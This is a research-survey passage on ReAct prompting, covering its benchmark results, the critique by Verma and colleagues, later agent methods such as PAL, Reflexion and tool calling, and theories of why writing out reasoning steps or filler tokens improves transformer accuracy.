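
Even with access to Wikipedia, ReAct reached 6% of its right answers through invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought. In one case, the question was which of two board games, San Marco and About Time, came out first. The model instead found a district of Venice and a 2013 film with those names, concluded that San Marco was older, and was marked correct.

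More than a quarter of the sampled answers marked wrong were correct. For example, one reference answer was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama", so "Psych" was marked wrong. If the samples are representative, accepting such answers would raise both methods' accuracy to just under 50%. Some reference answers were also out of date. One question was about the size of a hotel that had since expanded, and only ReAct found the current figure.

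### Where the 34 points come from

ReAct's gains were larger in tasks that require many actions, such as ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The player gets a goal, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop, and types commands to move around and handle objects. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps.

For each of six types of task, Yao and colleagues wrote three trajectories and put two of them in each prompt. Counting both orders, this gave six prompts per type. They then removed the thoughts to make act-only prompts. (The act-only prompt that they print for cleaning tasks still contains one thought, so the removal may not have been complete.)

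In the knife game, the model with the act-only prompt found a knife, walked to a countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink without first going to the sink. Nothing happened, and it repeated the same round of failed commands until the attempt ended. With ReAct, the model picked up the knife, wrote that the next step was to go to the sink, went there, cleaned the knife and finished the task.

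The table gives the share of 134 test games that each method solved. BUTLER is an earlier system that learned by imitating about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task.

| Method | Average run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57 | 71 |
| Act-only | not given | 45 |
| BUTLER | not given | 37 |

The paper's abstract reports a 34-point lead for ReAct on ALFWorld, which compares the best of six ReAct runs (71%) with the best of eight BUTLER runs (37%). Someone who writes a single set of prompts can expect a score closer to ReAct's average of 57%. That is still 20 points above BUTLER's best run, and even ReAct's worst run scored 48%.

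GPT-2, a small model, had already done much better than BUTLER after an earlier project fine-tuned it on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because it had been trained on all the task types together.

Comparing ReAct with the act-only runs gives better evidence of where the gain comes from, because both used the same model and the same trajectories. Adding thoughts raised the success rate in all six pairs of runs, by a relative 62% on average. ReAct averaged 57%, which implies an act-only average of roughly 35%.

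The choice of exemplars also made a big difference. The paper lists a best score for each type of task, apparently picking the best prompt separately for each. Averaged over the six types, these scores are about 75% for ReAct and 64% for act-only, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to 11. Each type has only about 20 games, so the best of six results partly reflects luck. Still, act-only prompting could do much better than it did in its best overall run.

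GPT-3 solved 78.4% of the same games using the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, so PaLM's 71% with ReAct wasn't just a lucky match between that model and one set of prompts.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The model gets an instruction, such as to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140, and succeeds if the product it buys meets every requirement. On 500 instructions, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time and the act-only prompt 30.1%. The best trained system succeeded 29.1% of the time and human experts 59.6%. Since the act-only prompt roughly matched the trained system, nearly all of ReAct's lead over that system came from the thoughts. The trained system learned from 1,012 human trajectories according to the ReAct paper, but Yao and Cao put the number at about 90,000.

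In one example, the task was to buy a 16-pack of apple-cinnamon banana chips for less than $50. With the act-only prompt, the model bought the first product on the list, a 100-pack of strawberry-banana crisps for $85. With ReAct, it compared three products in a thought and chose one that came in the right flavour. In its next thought, it approved the pack of 6 but then clicked on the correct pack of 16, so even in a successful trajectory, the action didn't always follow the thought.

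### Which thoughts help?

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the kind of thought matters. The closest earlier system was Inner Monologue, which Wenlong Huang and colleagues built in 2022 to control robots. It feeds descriptions of the robot's surroundings back to a language model as text. Yao and colleagues argue that its "monologue" covers only the state of the environment and what the robot still has to do.

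They rewrote their ALFWorld exemplars to imitate this style. In the rewritten exemplars, the player states its current subgoal before nearly every action, such as needing to find a lettuce, but never works out whether a subgoal is complete, what the next one is or where an object is likely to be.

The best run with these prompts solved 53% of games, compared with 71% for ReAct. The averages are closer, at 48% and 57%, and these prompts did better than ReAct on cleaning tasks, averaging 59% against 39%. In the knife game, the model failed after writing that it needed to find "a clean knife". It treated the first knife it found as clean, put it on the countertop and then kept trying to put it there again.

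This is moderate evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. The imitation had more thoughts as well as simpler ones, so the comparison changed two things at once, and it didn't test the original robot system.

Yao and colleagues also let a person edit the model's thoughts in a game it had failed. The person removed an invented statement from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task. The content of the thoughts therefore affected the model's actions, at least in this game. The invented statement also shows that the model could still make things up with ReAct, despite the 0% in the HotpotQA sample.

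### The case against the thoughts

The most direct challenge to ReAct comes from three researchers at Arizona State University. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed the exemplars in the ALFWorld prompts and measured the effect on the success rate. A longer version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added act-only prompts and WebShop. The researchers used newer models because PaLM was no longer available.

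They first altered the thoughts in four main ways:

- Plan first: all the thoughts move to the start, before any action.
- Placebo: every thought becomes "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."
- Reversed: the sentences within a thought change places.
- Failed actions: the player tries two things that don't work. The prompt that the researchers print for this version contains no thoughts at all.

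Success rates in percent, from the 2025 version, were:

| Model | ReAct | Act-only | Plan first | Placebo | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 34.3 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 44.0 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 | 26.7 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 |

Reversing the sentences changed each score by less than 10 points. Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the content of the thoughts nor their place among the actions explains ReAct's performance.

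They then left the thoughts alone and changed the tasks in the exemplars. ReAct's original prompts always used two exemplars of the same type as the test game, such as two cleaning tasks before a new cleaning task. Replacing one or both with another type had these effects:

| Model | Both same type | One different | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
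| GPT-4 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60.0 | 6.6 |

When the prompt had no exemplar of the right type, every model failed nearly all the games. Verma and colleagues argue that the models succeed mostly by retrieving and adapting a similar solution from the prompt, and that their apparent reasoning comes from the similarity between exemplar and task.

### How much of the critique holds up?

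The collapse in the last column is too large and consistent to be chance, but part of it may simply be due to models not knowing the right command. Cleaning tasks came with two exemplars of cooling something, so the prompt presumably never showed the command for cleaning an object in the sink. The prompts for the GPT models didn't list the commands either, and without the right command a model will fail however well it reasons.

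But missing commands can't explain all the failures. When the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do the same with two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the task needed no new commands. So ReAct prompting, at least with these models, generalised poorly even to closely related tasks. This doesn't contradict the ALFWorld results of Yao and colleagues, who never tested exemplars from a different task type.

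Thoughts may still be useful even though similar exemplars matter. In the original experiments, the ReAct and act-only prompts used the same trajectories, so both were equally similar to the test games. Similarity could explain much of PaLM's overall score, but not the difference between 71% with ReAct and 45% with the act-only prompt.

The altered thoughts are also weaker evidence than they first seem. "Plan first" still has the model write a plan before it acts, and it beat the act-only prompt for three of the four models. This suggests that thoughts can be just as useful when they all come at the start, in a house where nothing changes unless the player changes it. As Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge, planning only at the start wouldn't work in an environment that changes by itself. It would also have been little use for the High Plains question.

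The placebo made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did slightly worse with ReAct than with the act-only prompt anyway. But Claude 3 Opus solved 34 of 60 games with ReAct and only 18 with the placebo, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for Claude.

Two of the other tests provide very little evidence. In one, the researchers replaced names in the exemplars with synonyms, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell to 1.6%. But the replacement also changed letters inside other words. In the published prompt, "open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato", so a model that copied its exemplars would have produced invalid commands.

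The other is WebShop, where every prompt scored below 10%, including the original ReAct prompt, which had scored 40% with PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen instructions were less similar to the exemplar. But Yao and colleagues' test instructions included requests for nightstands and banana chips, while their one exemplar was about buying deodorant. A difference in the set-up seems a more likely cause. Scores this low also make it hard to tell the prompts apart.

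The act-only results are a bigger problem for ReAct. For three of the models, ReAct and act-only differed by only eight or nine games, which could easily be luck. But GPT-4 solved 42 of 60 games with the act-only prompt and just 16 with ReAct. That gap is much too large to be chance, and it is the opposite of the PaLM result.

Thoughts can also mislead a model. In one failed game, the model had to put the pencil it was holding on a shelf. It wrote that the first shelf was empty, so it needed to find another, and it went from shelf to shelf until it decided that none would accept the pencil. It completed the same task with the plan-first prompt. GPT-3.5 Instruct also issued a command that the game rejected after 40% of its thoughts.

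The format of the replies may also have affected the results. Claude failed every game until the researchers told it to give one action at a time with no extra information. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to about 1%. GPT-4o solved no games with any prompt because it kept adding explanations that the game program couldn't read. GPT-4's poor result with ReAct could therefore reflect either bad reasoning or a chat model's trouble with a format designed for PaLM, and the success rates alone don't show which.

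## What happened to the reasoning-and-acting loop after ReAct?

Researchers soon changed parts of ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation, such as which component does the arithmetic or what happens after a failed attempt. AI companies later built the cycle into their products and trained models to follow it, so users no longer had to write example trajectories.

### Letting Python do the arithmetic

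A chain of thought can set up a problem correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, had the model write its steps as Python code and let an interpreter run them. In one of their exemplars, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much she has left. With slightly simplified names, the solution is:

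```
money_at_start = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
answer = money_at_start - spent
```

The exemplar stops there, because calculating the 8 is Python's job.

On GSM8K, Codex scored 72.0% with PAL and 65.6% with chain of thought. Correcting the arithmetic in PaLM's chains of thought had raised its score by less than two points, so code may also help in other ways, perhaps by making the model name every quantity. Gao and colleagues found that meaningful variable names were critical.

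"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" also tested both methods on a harder version of GSM8K, which replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Chain of thought's accuracy fell to 23.1% and PAL's to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases examined, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning with the large number as with the original, so most of these failures were probably arithmetic errors. PAL's drop of 11 points must have another cause, since Python handles large numbers easily. Some of the altered problems may no longer have made sense.

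PAL's advantage on the original GSM8K problems shrinks with voting. Over 40 samples, PAL scored 80.4% and chain of thought 78.0%.

Wenhu Chen and colleagues proposed nearly the same method, program of thoughts, in the same month. They reported an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought.

Gao and colleagues ran the program once, at the end, so the model never saw the result. They point out that one could instead run the code piece by piece and return each result to the model. Each piece of code would then be an action in ReAct's sense.

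### Notes from a failed attempt

ReAct carries no information from a failed attempt to the next one. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a step in which the model reads the trajectory of its failed attempt and writes a note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The prompt for the next attempt includes that note and up to two earlier ones.

On ALFWorld, GPT-3 using the notes solved 130 of 134 games (97%) within 12 rounds of attempts. ReAct with repeated attempts but no notes scored 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving after about six rounds. In a common failure, the model acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and the notes eliminated nearly all of these cases. The 97% counts a game as solved if any attempt succeeded, so it isn't comparable with the 71% from ReAct's best single run.

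Reflexion needs a way to detect failed attempts. In ALFWorld, the game signals when a task is complete, and a simple rule ended attempts that had repeated an action too often or taken more than 30 steps. On HotpotQA, a program checked whether each answer matched the reference answer and gave the model the result. Reflexion gained 20 points there, but someone asking a real question has no reference answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even large models may fail to revise wrong reasoning without reliable outside feedback.

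Still, the critique itself seems to help. In a version of HotpotQA where the prompt included the relevant text, the model scored 8 points higher when given a critique along with its previous attempt than when given the attempt alone.

### Planning every call, or trying several

A ReAct agent sends the model the whole trajectory again at every step, so long tasks use many tokens. Binfeng Xu and colleagues designed ReWOO (2023), short for "reasoning without observation", to avoid this. The model writes all its tool calls at the start, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. For the question about the basketball tournament, it could plan to look up the tournament's most valuable player, call the result E1, and then look up E1's team. A program runs the calls and fills in the placeholders, and the model then reads all the results and answers. Xu and colleagues reported that ReWOO used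 about a fifth as many tokens as ReAct on HotpotQA, with accuracy 4 points higher.

The drawback is that the model can't react to a surprise, such as the ambiguous name in the High Plains example.

Language agent tree search, or LATS, uses more computation to explore alternatives. Andy Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the model sample several possible next actions, try them and score the results. The search then continues from the most promising branch and can return to an earlier point if that branch goes badly. Tree of Thoughts had searched over reasoning steps in a similar way, but LATS also uses feedback from the environment. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of the 164 programming problems that OpenAI had written to test Codex. Reflexion had solved 91%, or about three fewer problems.

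LATS also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A program or a text game is easy to reset, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### From parsed text to structured calls

In the original ReAct set-up, a program had to find each action in the model's text, and it could fail when the model added extra explanations, as GPT-4o did on ALFWorld.

OpenAI added a more reliable method, function calling, to its developer interface in June 2023, and other companies offered similar features. The developer sends the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model returns a JSON object, such as `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "High Plains"}}`. The developer's program runs the search and sends back the result, and the model continues.

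The ReAct cycle fits this format easily. In *ToolSelf* (2026), the model writes its reasoning and a JSON call, receives the tool's response, and repeats these steps until it calls a tool that ends the task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) also builds its ReAct agents from function calls, and notes that early versions used plain text.

JSON may not be the best format for every model. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on calling tools through JSON and by writing a short Python script, much as in PAL. On 309 test items, 11 of the models did at least as well with code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code, but part of this gain reflects a weak starting point, since GPT-4o scored 81.9% with JSON. GPT-4o fell to 55.0% with code because it often wrote line breaks in a form that Python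 couldn't run.

Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when it had to make about 70 in JSON, but it could make all 100 with a script. The tools in these tests were stand-ins that only recorded their arguments, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model responds to what a tool returns.

### Training the model to reason between calls

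Yao and colleagues used exemplars because useful thoughts are hard to learn from scratch. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to start from scratch, however, because it can improve on what a pretrained model already does.

Search-R1, by Bowen Jin and colleagues (2025), is a fairly simple example. The model reasons in text and can write a search query at any point. A program inserts the search results, and the model continues reasoning. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right. Training skips the inserted results so that the model doesn't learn to imitate text it didn't write. The model learns from its own attempts, so nobody has to write example trajectories.

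AI companies now train their models to alternate between reasoning and acting. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach them when to use tools as well as how. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models, released the following month, describes "interleaved thinking", in which the model reasons again after receiving a tool's result. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trajectories of states, actions and observations have become the basic unit of learning for agents.

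### Does the ReAct format still help?

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, compared ReAct as plain text with structured tool calling on scientific tasks, such as identifying a molecule or running a simulation. These are the average scores, in percent, with equal weight for each of 17 settings:

| Model | ReAct as text | Structured tool calls |
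|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 32 |

Using ReAct instead of tool calls made little difference to Claude's and GPT-4o's scores on average. Claude wrote much more visible planning with ReAct, but its scores were only slightly higher. In the attempts that experts annotated, they marked 240 planning statements with ReAct and 34 with tool calls.

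GPT-OSS-120B mostly failed with ReAct, probably because of formatting. Across both formats, 41% of its attempts contained malformed responses, compared with 0.5% of Claude's, and Ríos-García and colleagues did not repair these responses. They conclude that the choice of format explains very little of the variation in success, but that is an average, and the wrong format can still badly hurt one model's results.

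A small model can benefit from ReAct's exemplars. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turbo Harness*, started with a basic tool-calling loop for Qwen3.5-9B, then added example trajectories and required a thought with each action:

| Test | Basic loop | With ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40.7 | 60.7 |
| ScienceWorld (text-based experiments) | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| DBBench (database questions) | 57.5 | 55.8 |
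| WebShop | 34.5 | 33.5 |

ReAct helped a lot on ALFWorld, one of the tests it was designed for. The gain was about 30 games out of 150, too many to be luck. ReAct made hardly any difference on the other tests. Zhang and colleagues added the thoughts and the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the gain.

Larger differences appear when the structure of the loop changes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds, the programs that supply a model's prompts and run its tools. The first was a standard ReAct loop, the second had the model write a plan before using any tools, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The questions came from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files.

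On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software error. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across the three scaffolds. The five models averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and 6.4 when planning first. This is similar to ReWOO's saving, although here the model could still respond to results while carrying out its plan.

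But ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, so the loop may not explain the whole gap. Starace also ran the models with their reasoning mode off. A model that reasons at length before each call might gain much less from a separate planner.

A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared a simple ReAct loop with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. For each, METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce.

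### What survives

Agents still use the cycle of thought, action and observation, but now often through structured calls instead of parsed text. METR describes ReAct simply as an agent that takes an action, sees the result and repeats, with no mention of exemplars. In *DeReAct* (2026), the prompt explains the cycle through instructions, which require exactly one thought and one action per response. They also rule out planning several steps ahead, although the original ReAct exemplars often began with a plan.

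The observations still seem useful. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) compared agents on mapping tasks with and without feedback after each step. With feedback, the leading models generally improved by more than 10% at setting the tools' parameters correctly, but they took extra steps. Researchers who build tests also value the loop's written record. *VAKRA* (2026), a test with up to 328 tools in one subject area, runs every model as a ReAct agent partly because the written thoughts show why it chose a tool. This assumes that the thoughts reflect the model's actual reasons.

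Instructions, tool descriptions and training have mostly replaced hand-written few-shot trajectories, at least for large models. Qwen3.5-9B's result on ALFWorld suggests that examples can still be worth adding for a small model in an unfamiliar environment.

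## Why does writing out steps make answers more accurate?

Researchers have several explanations for why a chain of thought helps even though, unlike a search result, it contains only what the model itself writes. Writing out steps may let the model do more computation before it answers. It may also replace one hard prediction with several easy ones. The worked examples in the prompt may mainly show the model what form its answer should take, or the model may be imitating solutions from its training data. More than one of these explanations can be true.

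### More computation in sequence

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). To generate a token, the model passes the text through each layer once. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, but it needs the output of the layer below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do one after another before it produces a token, however hard the question is.

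Writing out steps gets around the limit on how much a model can compute in one pass through its layers, because the next pass starts again at the first layer with an intermediate result already in the text.

A person can easily work out the final arrangement of five cups after many shuffles by writing down the arrangement after each one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this task. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options, while models that wrote out each arrangement could solve it.

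The written arrangements also gave those models more to learn from. To check whether this explained the difference, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results but didn't feed them back as input. On the shuffling task and two others that seem to require many operations in sequence, these models always did worse than models that wrote out steps. The gap was largest for models with few layers.

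### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have proved results about this limit using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. TC⁰ is roughly the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, though each layer can be very wide. NC¹ includes problems that may need more layers as the input gets longer. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but this is unproved.

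Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, assumed that the two classes differ. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly answer every problem in arithmetic or linear equations once the problems are long enough, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in their length. A transformer that writes out the steps can correctly solve any of the arithmetic problems with five layers of fixed width, and any of the equations with four. To keep the proofs manageable, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, so there are only finitely many numbers and each can be a single token.

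Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written tokens matters. For an input of length n, and under standard conjectures, their results are:

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, at best |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine, which reads one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state |
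| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup task fits the third row, because the state is just the current arrangement of the cups. The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer that rescales the numbers between layers in a modified way.

Li and colleagues proved that T written tokens are enough for a model to evaluate any logical circuit with T gates. The model computes one gate per token and looks up the outputs of earlier gates in the text. Their construction can use different parameters for each input length, which real models can't do.

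They also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a transformer that stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits can't directly tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of 1s. This is the coin-flip task that Wei and colleagues used, but with many more people.

This picture hasn't changed much since. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. With an unlimited chain, transformers can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

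### What they leave open about trained models

The theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal parameters. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, their positive results don't imply that a model can learn to use intermediate steps well.

Feng and colleagues tested learning separately by training small transformers on four tasks, with a million examples in each training set. Three-layer models that wrote out solutions were almost perfect on all four, while models of up to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. After training on arithmetic with 1 to 15 operators, a model that wrote steps also did well on problems with 16 to 18. This is good evidence that training can find such solutions, but each model had seen many worked solutions to a single type of problem. Feng and colleagues say their work doesn't explain how a prompt triggers a chain of thought in a general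 language model.

The limits on direct answers also apply only to sufficiently long inputs. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps, and GPT-3's 96 layers may be enough for that. The model may have failed at such problems because it never learned to do the steps internally. Serial computation is therefore a convincing explanation for gains on long calculations, but it is less clearly the reason for gains on short ones.

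### Easier steps, and errors that multiply

Steps can also help simply because each one is easier than the whole problem. But a chain has to get all of them right. If a solution has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and any error ruins the answer, then

P(correct answer) = pⁿ

Making each step slightly more reliable makes a long chain much more reliable. With five steps, a success rate of 0.90 per step gives an overall success rate of 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59, while 0.99 per step gives 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. Over 50 steps, even 0.99 per step gives only about 0.61.

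Writing out steps improves accuracy when pⁿ, the chance of getting all n steps right if each succeeds with probability p, is higher than the chance of getting the answer directly. PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K with standard prompting, and a five-step chain would match that if each step succeeded just 71% of the time. On the one-step problems in SingleOp, PaLM already scored 94.1% directly, so even a two-step chain would need 97% per step to match it. This helps explain why PaLM gained so much on GSM8K and nothing on SingleOp.

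The formula underestimates accuracy when a model notices and corrects its mistakes. It also implies that the small models in the experiments by Feng and colleagues must have been very reliable. Solving five equations took about 500 tokens, so a model that can't correct itself would have to average no more than about one error per 50,000 tokens to get 99% of such problems right.

None of this explains why the individual steps should be easier. For factual questions, one answer is that the training data contains them. *Why think step by step?* (2023), by Ben Prystawski and two colleagues, gives the example of the climate in France's capital. Text that connects France directly with an oceanic climate in its capital may be rare, but there is plenty about Paris being the capital of France and about the weather in Paris. The model can combine these through an intermediate variable c, the capital:

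P(climate | France) = Σ_c P(climate | c) × P(c | France)

Writing "the capital of France is Paris" fixes c, and the model then only has to continue a familiar kind of sentence about Paris.

Prystawski and colleagues tested this by training models on artificial data in which each sample showed only some of the variables. Intermediate steps helped only when variables that directly influence each other tended to appear together. This explains how a chain of thought can help even when a question needs no long calculation. It also suggests that connecting two facts through a third adds little if the two already appear together often in the training data.

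### Dots, equations and reasoning that comes too late

Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 2022 with three altered prompts. In the first, the examples replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. This gave the model extra tokens but no written intermediate results. The second prompt kept only the equation. The third put the chain of thought after the answer, so the examples still contained reasoning, but the model had to answer before writing out its own.

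These are the accuracies, in percent, for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters:

| What comes before the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard prompting) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Nothing (reasoning after the answer) | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |

Outputting dots instead of reasoning didn't help on any of these sets, so extra tokens alone weren't enough for LaMDA. Reasoning after the answer did hardly any better than standard prompting, which counts against the idea that exemplars with reasoning help only by activating useful knowledge. It also helped little on Sports Understanding, where LaMDA scored 59.5% with standard prompting, 63.0% with reasoning after the answer and 85.8% with a chain of thought before it.

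Writing only an equation before the answer gave most of the chain-of-thought gain on SVAMP, where problems take one or two steps, and about half of it on MAWPS. It didn't help on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems are too complicated to turn into an equation without first working through them in words.

Their example is a problem in which Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. It took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, a confusion the explanation predicts. But the equation equals 9, which happens to be the right answer, so LaMDA's answer was wrong because of bad arithmetic. With a chain of thought, LaMDA worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total.

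### Exemplars with bad reasoning

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), by Boshi Wang and colleagues, found that models given exemplars with invalid reasoning kept at least 80% of the performance they had with correct ones. If models learned how to solve problems from the exemplars, bad reasoning in them should have done much more harm.

Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reproduce examples of the flawed exemplars. In this one, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left:

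| Exemplar | Steps | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 |
| Invalid reasoning | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39 |
| Numbers in the wrong places | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister had 32, then 74 − 35 = 39, then 42 were left | 39 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 21 |

The invalid version reaches 39 by subtracting an unexplained 6, but it still uses numbers from the question and works toward the answer in small steps. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the steps relevant to the question and in a sensible order mattered much more than valid logic.

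Aman Madaan and Amir Yazdanbakhsh reached a similar conclusion in *Text and Patterns* (2022). They changed one part of the exemplars at a time and found that it made almost no difference whether patterns such as equations were factually correct. In their view, the steps show the model what kind of thing to write, and the surrounding text helps it bring in common-sense knowledge. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) credits Madaan's later work with the related idea that the chain helps partly by retrieving relevant information and putting it into the text.

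These results concern the reasoning in the prompt, not the reasoning the model writes. Models given invalid exemplars still mostly wrote coherent reasoning. This fits the other evidence that exemplars mainly get a model to write out its steps, but it doesn't show that a model can reach right answers through invalid steps of its own.

Chia and colleagues then put correct and wrong explanations in the same prompt, labelling the wrong ones. With four exemplars, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with correct explanations alone to between 76.0% and 80.2%, depending on the kind of mistake. They argue that the model learns which mistakes to avoid, but this probably doesn't explain all of the gain. The highest of these scores came from wrong explanations about something else entirely, such as a woman growing her hair in an exemplar about chocolates, and GPT-3.5 was unlikely to make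 that mistake anyway.

### How dots can work after all

Li and colleagues say their theory explains why dots failed for LaMDA. Every dot is the same, so a dot can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. But dots do give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use those positions.

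In one of their tasks, 3SUM, the model gets a list of items and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. The task requires many additions, but none depends on the result of another. With enough dots, the model can add a different pair of items at each dot. The next layer can then check whether any third item completes a pair.

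Pfau and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 items, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them. They then tested whether the model used the dots by giving its last layer access to only some of them. Accuracy rose as more dots became available and reached 98% with 60% of them.

Learning to use the dots was difficult. Half of the training examples had to spell out the sums of pairs for the model to learn a method that works in parallel. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than direct answers. In eight out of nine runs, training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results also failed to teach the model to use the dots.

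Dots can fail in a prompt because a word problem usually needs one result before the next step can begin, and dots don't provide that result. Even when the work could be done in parallel, a model may not have learned to spread it over meaningless tokens, since ordinary step-by-step solutions are poor training for that. In theory, written steps can take a transformer beyond TC⁰, which no polynomial number of dots can do.

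Newer models benefit from such filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that counting upward before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without reasoning in words.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger effects in two open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. Accuracy improved less when the task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, rising from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3.

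Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the models computed at the filler tokens. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at a given layer into the token it would predict from that state. In the atomic-number task, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second number later, and their sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

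To test whether the model's internal states at the filler tokens affected its answer, researchers replaced them with those from another question. On a task that required recalling one fact, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

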